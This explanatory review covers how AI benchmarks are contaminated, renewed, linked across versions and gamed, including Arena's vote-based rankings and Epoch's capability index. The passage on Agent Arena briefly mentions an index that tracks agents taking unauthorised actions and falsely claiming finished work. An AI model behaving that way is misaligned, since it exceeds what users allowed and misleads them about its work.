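The researchers converted all of Olmo's later-stage training data and 1% of its broad first-stage data into embeddings. They retrieved the closest matches to each test question and had Google's Gemini judge which were duplicates. Every MBPP question had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set. Developers' published filters, which mostly look for matching text, removed at most 6.5% of the duplicates. The researchers also found exact copies of almost half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported results. The developers have since fixed this.

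The team checked whether duplicates matter by training Olmo on copies or reworded versions of half of a benchmark and testing it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Training on texts that were similar to the questions but weren't duplicates barely helped. Scores on a related test of detective stories also barely changed, but that comparison is weak because Olmo's accuracy on the test was close to chance.

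The team then mixed in duplicates at a realistic rate, about four in every 10,000 training examples. This still raised accuracy on the unpractised MuSR questions by 10–11 points in Olmo and two Qwen models. The figure isn't an estimate of how much contamination inflated Olmo's own MuSR score, because the search had found no MuSR-like problems in Olmo's data. The effects varied between benchmarks. On MBPP, reworded duplicates added seven points on the unpractised half and two on the practised half.

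These results weaken the case for date cuts. If a developer trains a model on LiveBench questions from 2025, or on thousands of imitations of them, that practice will still help with a June 2026 question of the same form. The date only rules out the model having memorized that particular question. Spiesberger and colleagues didn't compare older and newer questions, so nobody yet knows how large this effect is on a live benchmark. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so the effect may be smaller for harder questions.

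*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much a model gains from having seen the answer to a specific question. Singh generated 2,048 families of small database and Python tasks. In each task, the model had to choose one of four values to complete a program. Only a private record, filed under an arbitrary key, stated the right value. A model that hadn't seen the record couldn't work out the answer by reasoning, so it should be right 25% of the time.

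For each model and type of task, Singh then trained two adapters (small sets of extra parameters), one on the records for half of the families and the other on the records for the rest. Every family therefore had one score with exposure and one without, and the difference couldn't come from one half being easier. The last two columns show the gain when the test used a paraphrase of the task, or the same task with a different database layout or programming interface.

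| Model and tasks | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain in points | Gain, paraphrased | Gain, new layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

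Paraphrasing hardly reduced the gain from contamination, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had found that new wording or new numbers eliminated it on MATH. The results probably differ because the models in Singh's tasks needed to remember only a single pairing of key and value, which stayed correct in every version.

The size of the gains is a poor guide to the effect of a typical leak. The adapters saw each record dozens of times, but Singh ran them at only 28–44% of their full strength, and different settings would have produced different gains. The direction of the effect is well established, however, and it is a reason to prefer date cuts to rewording. A reworded question can still trigger a remembered answer, but a model can't have seen a record that didn't exist when its training data ended.

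### Hidden and rewritten questions

Organisers can also protect questions by never publishing them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 programming tasks written by practising engineers, of which 24 are public and 76 hidden. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that may be due to chance. The other five models scored between 32% and 47%.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) keeps all its live test items private but maintains a public leaderboard for over 50 models. In one task, models must spot grammatical errors that linguists wrote in 30 languages. The best model scored only 0.36, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1.

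A hidden test can stay the same for years, so its scores are easier to compare over time than those of a live benchmark. But outsiders can't check its questions, and public tests have needed a lot of checking. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. An organiser could do this for a hidden test, but readers would have to take the audit on trust. The questions also don't stay entirely secret, since testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

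*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing tests in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. When a language model reads a question, it turns the text into arrays of numbers and uses them to write its answer. Benchmark organisers would publish some of these arrays instead of the text. Training normally requires the text, so the arrays alone would be of little use for training.

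Every model produces different arrays, so testers would have to translate them from one model to another. The proposal relies on research suggesting that this is possible, but any information lost in translation would look like a lack of ability. Testers would also need access to each model's internals, which the developers of the strongest commercial models don't normally give.

Rewriting old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In a parameterised question, software fills in new numbers and calculates the new answer, so it can produce any number of versions. "A baker packs 12 boxes of 8 rolls" can become 15 boxes of 6. A model that has only memorised the answer "96" will get the new version wrong, but one that has practised on hundreds of questions about boxes of rolls can still get it right. The new versions are also no harder than the original.

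A more drastic rewrite can make questions much harder, but it may also change what they test. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) took 80 programming problems that top models solved completely in Python and JavaScript, and asked for the same programs in five obscure languages, including Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best score in any of the five was 11.2%, even though the model could see its errors and had up to five tries.

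Leaked answers are unlikely here, since Python has at least 340 times as many projects on GitHub as any of the five languages. Sharma and Chopra interpret the drop as a failure to apply known methods in unfamiliar languages. But these languages are awkward by design, and a good human programmer would struggle with them too. A low score is therefore weak evidence about whether the model had really learned to program in Python.

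### Fresh questions that are no longer hard

Competition organisers write mathematics papers for students, who are about as good each year as the last, so the difficulty stays roughly constant while models improve. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, noted in June that GLM-5.2 had scored 94.4% on the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament but ranked only ninth on that leaderboard. The eight models above it were within 5.6 points of each other, less than two problems on a paper of 30. Some may have been trained on the problems by then, but a new paper for the same students would probably not separate these models much better.

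This limit applies less to software faults, because some take an expert days to fix. But their supply depends on people continuing to report faults and publish the fixes. As programmers hand more of this work to AI, one of the models being tested may have written the fix in the answer key. That could favour the model if the project's tests happen to match the way it usually writes code.

Maintainers can make new questions harder by moving to harder sources, as LiveBench's maintainers did, or by keeping only the questions that current models fail. Pigott chose the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks partly because they were difficult for the leading models of the time. Selecting tasks this way brings back the problems of adversarial filtering, including the penalty for the models used to select them.

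## Leaderboards built from users' votes

A live benchmark needs a correct answer for every new question, so it depends on sources that supply answers, such as competitions or bug fixes. Vote-based leaderboards rely on users' preferences instead.

The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in April 2023. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*, the project became an independent company, LMArena, in April 2025 and changed its name to Arena in January 2026. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

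### From a prompt to a rank

In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any prompt, such as "Plan three days in Lisbon with a toddler", and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and the researchers filter out conversations that mention a model or its developer.

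Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a score and assumes that only the difference between two scores affects who wins. On the scale the leaderboard uses, which is also common in chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

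where R_A and R_B are their scores. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of the votes. Software finds the set of scores that makes all the recorded votes most probable.

The method can also compare two models that users have never judged side by side. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A's rating is 200 points higher than C's, and A should beat C about 76% of the time. This assumes the votes all come from a similar mix of prompts.

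Confirming a small lead takes many votes. The last column below gives the number of direct votes, ignoring ties, needed for the expected lead to equal two standard errors.

| Lead | Expected share of votes | Direct votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 50 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | about 1,200 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | about 4,800 |
| 2 points | 50.3% | about 120,000 |

Votes from matches against other opponents also help to tell two models apart, but many models close together in the ranking remain statistically tied. Arena therefore now lists each model's rank with the best and worst ranks that the error margins allow.

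### New prompts and changing standards

This format avoids two problems of a fixed test. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so developers can't get the whole test in advance. The scores also have no maximum, since a better model can always win a larger share of its votes.

Some of the prompts are repeats, however. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to the AI company Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the collection by 20% on average, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January, so someone with one month's prompts already has a small part of the next month's test.

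The voters change as well. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change during that time. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so new voters can't fully explain the increase. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is good evidence for ranking models by comparison, because people's standards can rise without changing which of two answers they prefer.

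### Easy prompts

Many everyday requests do little to distinguish a much better model from a weaker one. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations, which is too close to a tie to show a difference with so few prompts.

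Easy prompts therefore narrow the gaps between models' scores. Suppose one model wins 75% of votes against another on hard prompts and 50% on easy ones. It would lead by 191 points if all the prompts were hard. If only a fifth are hard, it wins 55% of votes overall and leads by 35 points. The scores have no upper limit, but those of the best models can still be too close to show which model is better.

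One remedy is to select harder prompts automatically. Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 user prompts that software chose for qualities such as complexity, required knowledge and the need for problem-solving. AI judges compare the answers, so a developer can test a model without waiting for votes. According to LLM Stats' *Arena Hard*, the benchmark has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human ranking and provides three times as much separation between models as MT-Bench, an older test.

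Selecting prompts for their content avoids the penalty that adversarial filtering imposes on the model used as the filter. But Arena-Hard's prompts are public and no longer change, so it ages like any other fixed benchmark. Some also look easy now. One in the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, is a request for Ruby code to draw a cube.

A newer remedy is to count only the human votes cast on difficult prompts. In November 2025, Arena introduced Arena Expert, which selects prompts by how specific they are and how much reasoning they need. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, 5.5% of prompts qualify, compared with about a third for the older Hard category.

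LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares models' scores on general and expert prompts in December 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1,465. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok 1,440, a gap that corresponds to Opus winning about 65% of votes between the two. The harder prompts separate these models better, but voters may not have preferred the more accurate answers, since people often ask a difficult question because they don't know the answer.

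### Style and correctness

Voters may also prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group then running the site, introduced a ranking that adjusts for answer length and the number of headings, bold phrases and list items (LMSYS, 2024). The adjustment includes the differences between the two answers in these features in the Bradley-Terry calculation. If longer answers win 55% of votes whichever models wrote them, a model that wins 55% by writing longer answers is not ranked higher for it.

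The adjustment can go too far, since some answers are longer because they are more complete. It also can't detect a short, plainly formatted answer that is wrong.

Chiang and colleagues tested the voters' judgement on two pairs of models. They asked graduate students at Berkeley to compare the same answers as the voters, without knowing which models had written them, and to check the facts with a search engine. Each comparison took three to five minutes.

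| GPT-4 Turbo's share of wins against | Arena voters | First expert | Second expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The voters picked the same overall winner as the experts, but by a smaller margin. They agreed with individual experts on 73–83% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 79–90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. The test used models of very different quality, so it provides little evidence about how well voters can compare the best models of 2026.

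Arena has since begun checking facts itself. In July 2026, it described a system that extracts claims from answers and uses AI agents with web search to estimate how likely each is to be true. The system checked over 2 million claims, and about 87% of those from ordinary text conversations were correct. Models that did better with voters tended to be only slightly more accurate. Users can now switch to a ranking that gives factual accuracy a 25% weight, although the default still uses votes alone. Most top models lose points as that weight increases.

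This is the strongest recent evidence that votes miss something important, but it compares models' overall scores rather than individual votes, so it doesn't show how often voters picked a false answer over a true one. A model can also score well on accuracy by making few claims, because the system doesn't penalise omissions. For expert questions, the system checks only claims that an AI agent can verify online, so a flawed argument built from true statements could pass.

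*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. This objection is too sweeping for the early years, when voters and fact-checking experts picked the same winners, but it is more serious now that many answers are good enough that a casual reader misses their errors.

### Private tests and unequal data

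The most detailed criticism of Arena concerns how it treated the companies it ranked. Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering about 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers. The researchers disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

Arena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and published scores only for models that became public. A developer could therefore test many versions and release the one with the highest score. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased models from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

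Some of that version's lead would be luck. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. To test this on the real site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them.

Arena replied that the two copies' error margins overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

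The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent results for its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate. A score from 3,000 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of about six points, so the highest score among 50 identical versions would be about 14 points too high.

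New votes after release gradually remove the part of the lead that is due to luck, but any real difference in how much Arena's voters like each version remains. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059. Arena approves of developers finding their best model this way, but the highest-scoring version is the best only if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality.

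Private testing also gives developers more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data, Google 19.2%, fully open-source models 8.9% between them, and models that were public but not fully open 29.7%. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% that Singh and colleagues estimated for the two kinds of open model combined.

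To test how useful Arena data could be, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model on different mixtures. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, while the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was slightly lower with the Arena data, at 65.9% instead of 66.5%. This shows that training on Arena's prompts can improve performance on similar prompts without any broader gain. But a model might not gain as much on the live leaderboard because, as Arena correctly objected, Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts.

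The researchers also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on older prompts even as the mix of prompts changes. The non-English share rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that was especially good at Russian would never benefit from that change.

Arena made some of the changes the researchers wanted. Since September 2025, it has marked scores from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. In the policy it published in April 2026, Arena also promises a public list of retired models. If a developer gets a score for a model shortly before releasing it, the released model must be the same as the tested one.

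But the policy still lets developers test several private versions, subject to capacity, and gives them the results and conversation data privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, and publish every score. Without those two changes, a developer can choose the version that Arena's voters like best and leave the others unpublished.

### Manipulated votes

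Anyone can vote, so a developer's supporters could try to raise its model's score. Because the site hides the models' names, they would first have to recognise that model's answers, for example by their style.

Chiang and colleagues proposed a test that flags suspicious users by comparing their votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 normal users and 25 suspicious ones, who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts. At one setting, it flagged 13 of the suspicious users and one normal user.

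This test works badly when two models are evenly matched. If each has won half of the earlier votes between them, a vote for either is unremarkable, so a supporter could vote for the same model every time without looking unusual. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, mainly to exclude people who vote arbitrarily.

When models' scores are close, even a little manipulation can be worthwhile. Suppose a model has 27,000 votes, mostly from matchups with equally rated opponents. About 160 extra wins would raise its score by two points, which can be enough to overtake several competitors. The manipulator would need far more than 160 conversations, because the site chooses which models appear. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and others, which found that removing a handful of votes can change which model ranks first.

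### Experts and completed tasks

Other arenas try to find out more about the voters or rely less on their opinions. Scale Labs, part of a company that supplies AI training data, used job titles from users' résumés to sort 108,176 prompts from its arena by profession. A lawyer's votes on legal answers are probably more informative than a random visitor's. But a job title is only indirect evidence that someone can judge a particular answer, and a lawyer may still vote without checking it.

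Arena's Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks that involve using tools. The ranking is based on signs of success or failure during the task, such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. For example, a user working with a spreadsheet built by an agent may discover that the totals are wrong, which would be easy to miss when comparing two written answers.

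These signals can also be misleading. One originally measured whether a model fixed its mistakes after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026 to count every turn it could judge. In October, it added an Alignment Index, which records whether agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or claim to have finished work they haven't.

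Arena is also reducing its dependence on new votes. Its *Product Changelog* describes AutoEvals, a system introduced in July 2026 that ranks models using reward models trained on past votes to predict people's preferences. This is faster, but the reward models may learn to overlook the same errors that voters do.

### The ranking in late 2026

The leading models' scores were very close in the week of 16–22 November 2026. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the main text ranking with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520 and Gemini 4 Neon with 1,513. The models ranked seventh to tenth were within two points of each other. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1,503 points, the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined the leaderboard in February.

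The leaderboard can still register progress. In early September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1,507 points, plus or minus five, so the top score had risen by 20 points in under three months. Over the same period, Opus 4.6 slipped only from 1,505 to 1,503. But a model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53% of votes. When an old model and a new one tie, the votes can't show whether the two are equally capable, the prompts are too easy or the voters can't see the difference.

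## How long renewed benchmarks stay useful

A benchmark whose questions keep changing stays useful as long as it separates the best current models and its scores are comparable from one version to the next. Without comparable scores, it can rank this month's models but can't show how much they have improved on last year's. If the best models all score about the same, it can still show earlier progress but can't rank them.

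### Measuring separation

The best evidence on the first condition comes from Akhtar and colleagues, who found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error to get R, then calculated a saturation index, exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. They classed saturation as high at 0.7 or above and very low below 0.01.

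If the best model scores 90% on 1,000 questions and the fifth scores 86%, the ordinary standard error of the gap is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000 + 0.86 × 0.14/1,000), or about 1.5 points. But Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, which is about 32 here.

| Number of questions in the formula | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
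| 32 (the square root) | 8.2 points | 0.49 | 0.79 | High |
| 1,000 (the full number) | 1.5 points | 2.76 | 0.0005 | Very low |

The same two scores therefore put the benchmark in opposite categories. The researchers used the square root because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full number the largest would have dominated the results. The choice was practical, but 1,000 independent questions carry more information than 32. Models also tend to fail the same questions, which usually makes the true standard error of the gap even smaller than 1.5 points. The index is therefore strongly biased towards finding saturation. If the best model scores 90% on 1,000 questions, the fifth-best has to be about five points behind to keep the benchmark out of the "high" category, whereas less than one point would be enough if the index used the full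 number of questions.

When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Their order changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the noise ceiling, so a tie at 79% counts the same as a tie at 99%. Some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated, as the researchers define those terms.

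They published the details for five benchmarks. The last column below repeats their calculation with the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with the full number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
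| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench are both live benchmarks, and the published index rates both as highly saturated. LiveCodeBench gets that rating only when the index is calculated with the square root instead of the full number. LiveBench scores 0.70 even with the full number, so regularly replacing its questions had not kept the top models' scores apart. Those models were tied at around 79%, which leaves plenty of room for a better model to score higher.

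### Age, size and secrecy

Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when they analysed many properties together, a benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. With the same scores of 90% and 86%, a benchmark of 10,000 questions would get an index of 0.47 instead of 0.79. Using more questions is still good advice, since a larger test measures small gaps more precisely.

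The effect of age may be stronger than the study suggests. It covered only benchmarks still in use at one point in time, and most of them had to appear in at least five developers' reports. Benchmarks that developers mastered and quickly dropped would be missing, and many of those would be old by now.

Hidden test sets seemed to offer no protection against saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one. Suppose a public benchmark has a 50% chance of being saturated and a hidden one has a 25% chance. A sample of four hidden benchmarks would still include at least two saturated ones about 26% of the time, and so would look no better than the public ones. The researchers' advice not to rely on secrecy alone is sensible, but their data can't rule out a sizeable benefit from hidden test sets.

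Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Whether models chose from a list of answers or wrote their own made no reliable difference to saturation, and whether the questions followed a template made little difference.

Akhtar and colleagues also suggest that collecting data adversarially or updating it regularly keeps a benchmark useful for longer, giving Dynabench as an example. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. None of its six hypotheses compared updated benchmarks with fixed ones, and Dynabench was not one of its 60 benchmarks.

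Even a gap larger than the noise may not mean much. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared the leading models on ten public leaderboards that each average scores over several tasks or datasets. Oh checked whether the model with the better average won on more than 60% of the tasks, whether its lead was more than a fifth of the typical variation between tasks, and whether it would still lead if any fifth of the tasks were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the winner failed at least one of these checks.

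On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, and using all 57 subjects instead of seven barely changed the failure rate. Adding questions makes an average more precise but can't make one model better in every subject.

### Comparing successive versions

Suppose the best model of 2025 scored 70% on that year's version of a benchmark, and the best model of 2026 scores 60% on the new version. The new questions are probably harder, but the scores don't show how much harder, or whether the 2026 model is better. This limits research on the pace of progress. When Epoch AI studied whether AI progress had sped up, the main constraint was the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models.

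The simplest way to compare models tested on different versions is to run the old model on the new questions, as Dynaboard allowed. If the old model, A, scores 40% on the 2026 version and the new model, B, scores 60%, B is 20 points ahead. However, commercial developers eventually withdraw old models, and the number of runs grows with every version. If ten new models arrive with each version, testing every model so far on the twentieth version takes 200 runs. The oldest models would probably all score close to zero, which would make them hard to tell apart.

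Organisers can instead keep some old questions in the new version as anchors. Suppose both versions include the same 100 questions, and model A got 70 of them right on the old version while model B gets 85 right on the new one. B is probably the better model despite its lower overall score. The standard error of that 15-point difference is nearly six points, so 100 anchors are enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one.

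Anchors also bring back the risk of contamination, since they may have been public for a year by the time B's developer trains it. Keeping the anchors secret reduces this risk but prevents outsiders from checking them.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, can compare students who sat different exams. In its one-parameter form, each model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty *b*. The chance of a correct answer is

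P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*))).

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals the model's ability. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all the questions in a benchmark version are equally difficult.

1. Set the difficulty of the 2025 questions to 0. Model A gets 73% of them right, so its ability is 1.
2. A also takes the 2026 version and gets 50%, so the new questions have a difficulty of 1.
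3. Model B takes only the 2026 version and gets 73%. Its ability is one unit above the difficulty, so it is 2.
4. The formula predicts that B would get 88% on the 2025 version, which it never took.

Only one model has to take both versions, although in practice organisers would want several. Leaked answers to the old version can still make newer models seem to have improved more than they have. If A had memorised some of the 2025 answers and scored 88% instead of 73%, the estimates would be 2 for A's ability, 2 for the difficulty of the 2026 questions and 3 for B's ability. The gap between A and B would stay the same, but both would appear one unit further ahead of older models that took only the 2025 version.

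### Why questions chosen to defeat one model break the link

The formula assumes that a question is equally difficult for every model, so only the models' abilities affect which model is more likely to answer it correctly. Questions chosen because one model fails them violate this assumption.

Suppose the organisers had built the 2026 version entirely from questions model A got wrong. A's answers vary a little between runs, so on a second attempt it scores 5%. Since its ability is 1, the formula puts the difficulty of the new questions at 3.9. Model C is as good as A and also got 73% on the 2025 version, but it tends to make different mistakes. It gets half of the new questions right, so the formula gives it an ability of 3.9 and implies it should have got 98% on the 2025 version.

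The first round of Adversarial NLI consisted of examples that BERT had gotten wrong, and RoBERTa scored 47.6% on it. Anyone who used BERT to link that round to an older test would have greatly overestimated how much better RoBERTa was.

Organisers can avoid the worst of this by linking benchmark versions only through models that had no part in choosing the questions. They should also leave out models closely related to the adversary, since Phang and colleagues found that models with the same pretrained base also fall in the rankings.

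Two problems would remain. Questions written to beat a model can test a different mix of skills. Bartolo's workers, for example, asked less about when things happened and more about why. Selecting questions that beat a model also collects wrongly labelled ones. A better model is less likely to match the answer key on those, whereas the formula assumes it is more likely to.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

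In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

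where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. If all the slopes were equal, this would be the one-parameter model on a different scale. Two models fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum.

The slope shows how quickly scores rise as models improve. The table compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

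| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of nearly equal capability better than WeirdML does, but only within a narrow range of capability. WeirdML works over a much wider range.

Models tested on several benchmarks link the whole collection. Mistral 7B, from 2023, scored 54% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, while GPT-5 scored 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. OTIS Mock AIME, a mock exam for an American school mathematics competition, is between the two in difficulty. In Epoch AI's published data for these three benchmarks, only five models have scores on both GSM8K and the mock exam. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the mock exam.

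That is a weak link, because small score differences near the ends of the curve reflect large differences in ability. Under the formula, going from 1% to 7% takes as much improvement as going from 27% to 73%. The index therefore relies on dozens of other benchmarks to fill such gaps, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

The difficulty of a renewed benchmark is hardest to estimate at its release, when most models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason.

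Their method is also awkward for benchmarks that change often. If an organiser split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, that benchmark would count twice. Twelve monthly versions of a live benchmark, entered separately, would get about twelve times the weight of one. If the organiser entered them as a single benchmark, the method would treat all twelve as equally hard.

The fitted scale predicts most scores fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation in benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the remaining errors show a pattern that a single number per model cannot capture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

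Ho and colleagues also checked their scale against the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that linking benchmarks recovers something that most of them miss individually. LiveBench was one of the few whose scores predicted task length less accurately than guessing the average would. Differences between its versions may be partly responsible, but the sample could also have been too small.

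Old scores on the ECI can change because Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results arrive. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.3 in one dataset and 147.1 in a later one. The scale also doesn't always separate successive record-holders. In the later data, the 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro (142.6 to 147.3) overlaps with the intervals for both o1, the previous record-holder, and o3, the next one.

The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers can inflate a model's ECI by training it to do well on particular benchmarks, and that developers of open-weight models seem to do this more. The index leaves out vote-based leaderboards because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two models with the highest ECI,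 met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. So the index can keep rising and ranking models without showing when a model is good enough for a particular job.

### How much time a harder version adds

The ECI formula also gives a rough estimate of a benchmark's useful life. Suppose a benchmark is useful while the best model scores between 20% and 80%. That range covers 2.77/α points on the ECI scale. If the best models gain *v* points a year, the benchmark lasts

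2.77 / (α × *v*) years.

Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, the best models would cross WeirdML's useful range in about two and a half years and ARC-AGI's in about 11 months. Both figures roughly match Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

A new version extends a benchmark's useful life only if it is harder. Seven extra ECI points of difficulty add about six months. New questions of the same difficulty add no time, but they do protect against memorised answers.

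To keep up with the trend, each yearly version has to be 14 points harder than the last. A model that scores 80% on the old version should then score only about 17% on the new one if the benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope, or about 57% if it has WeirdML's. Most live benchmarks don't aim to get this much harder each year, and mathematics competitions for students certainly don't.

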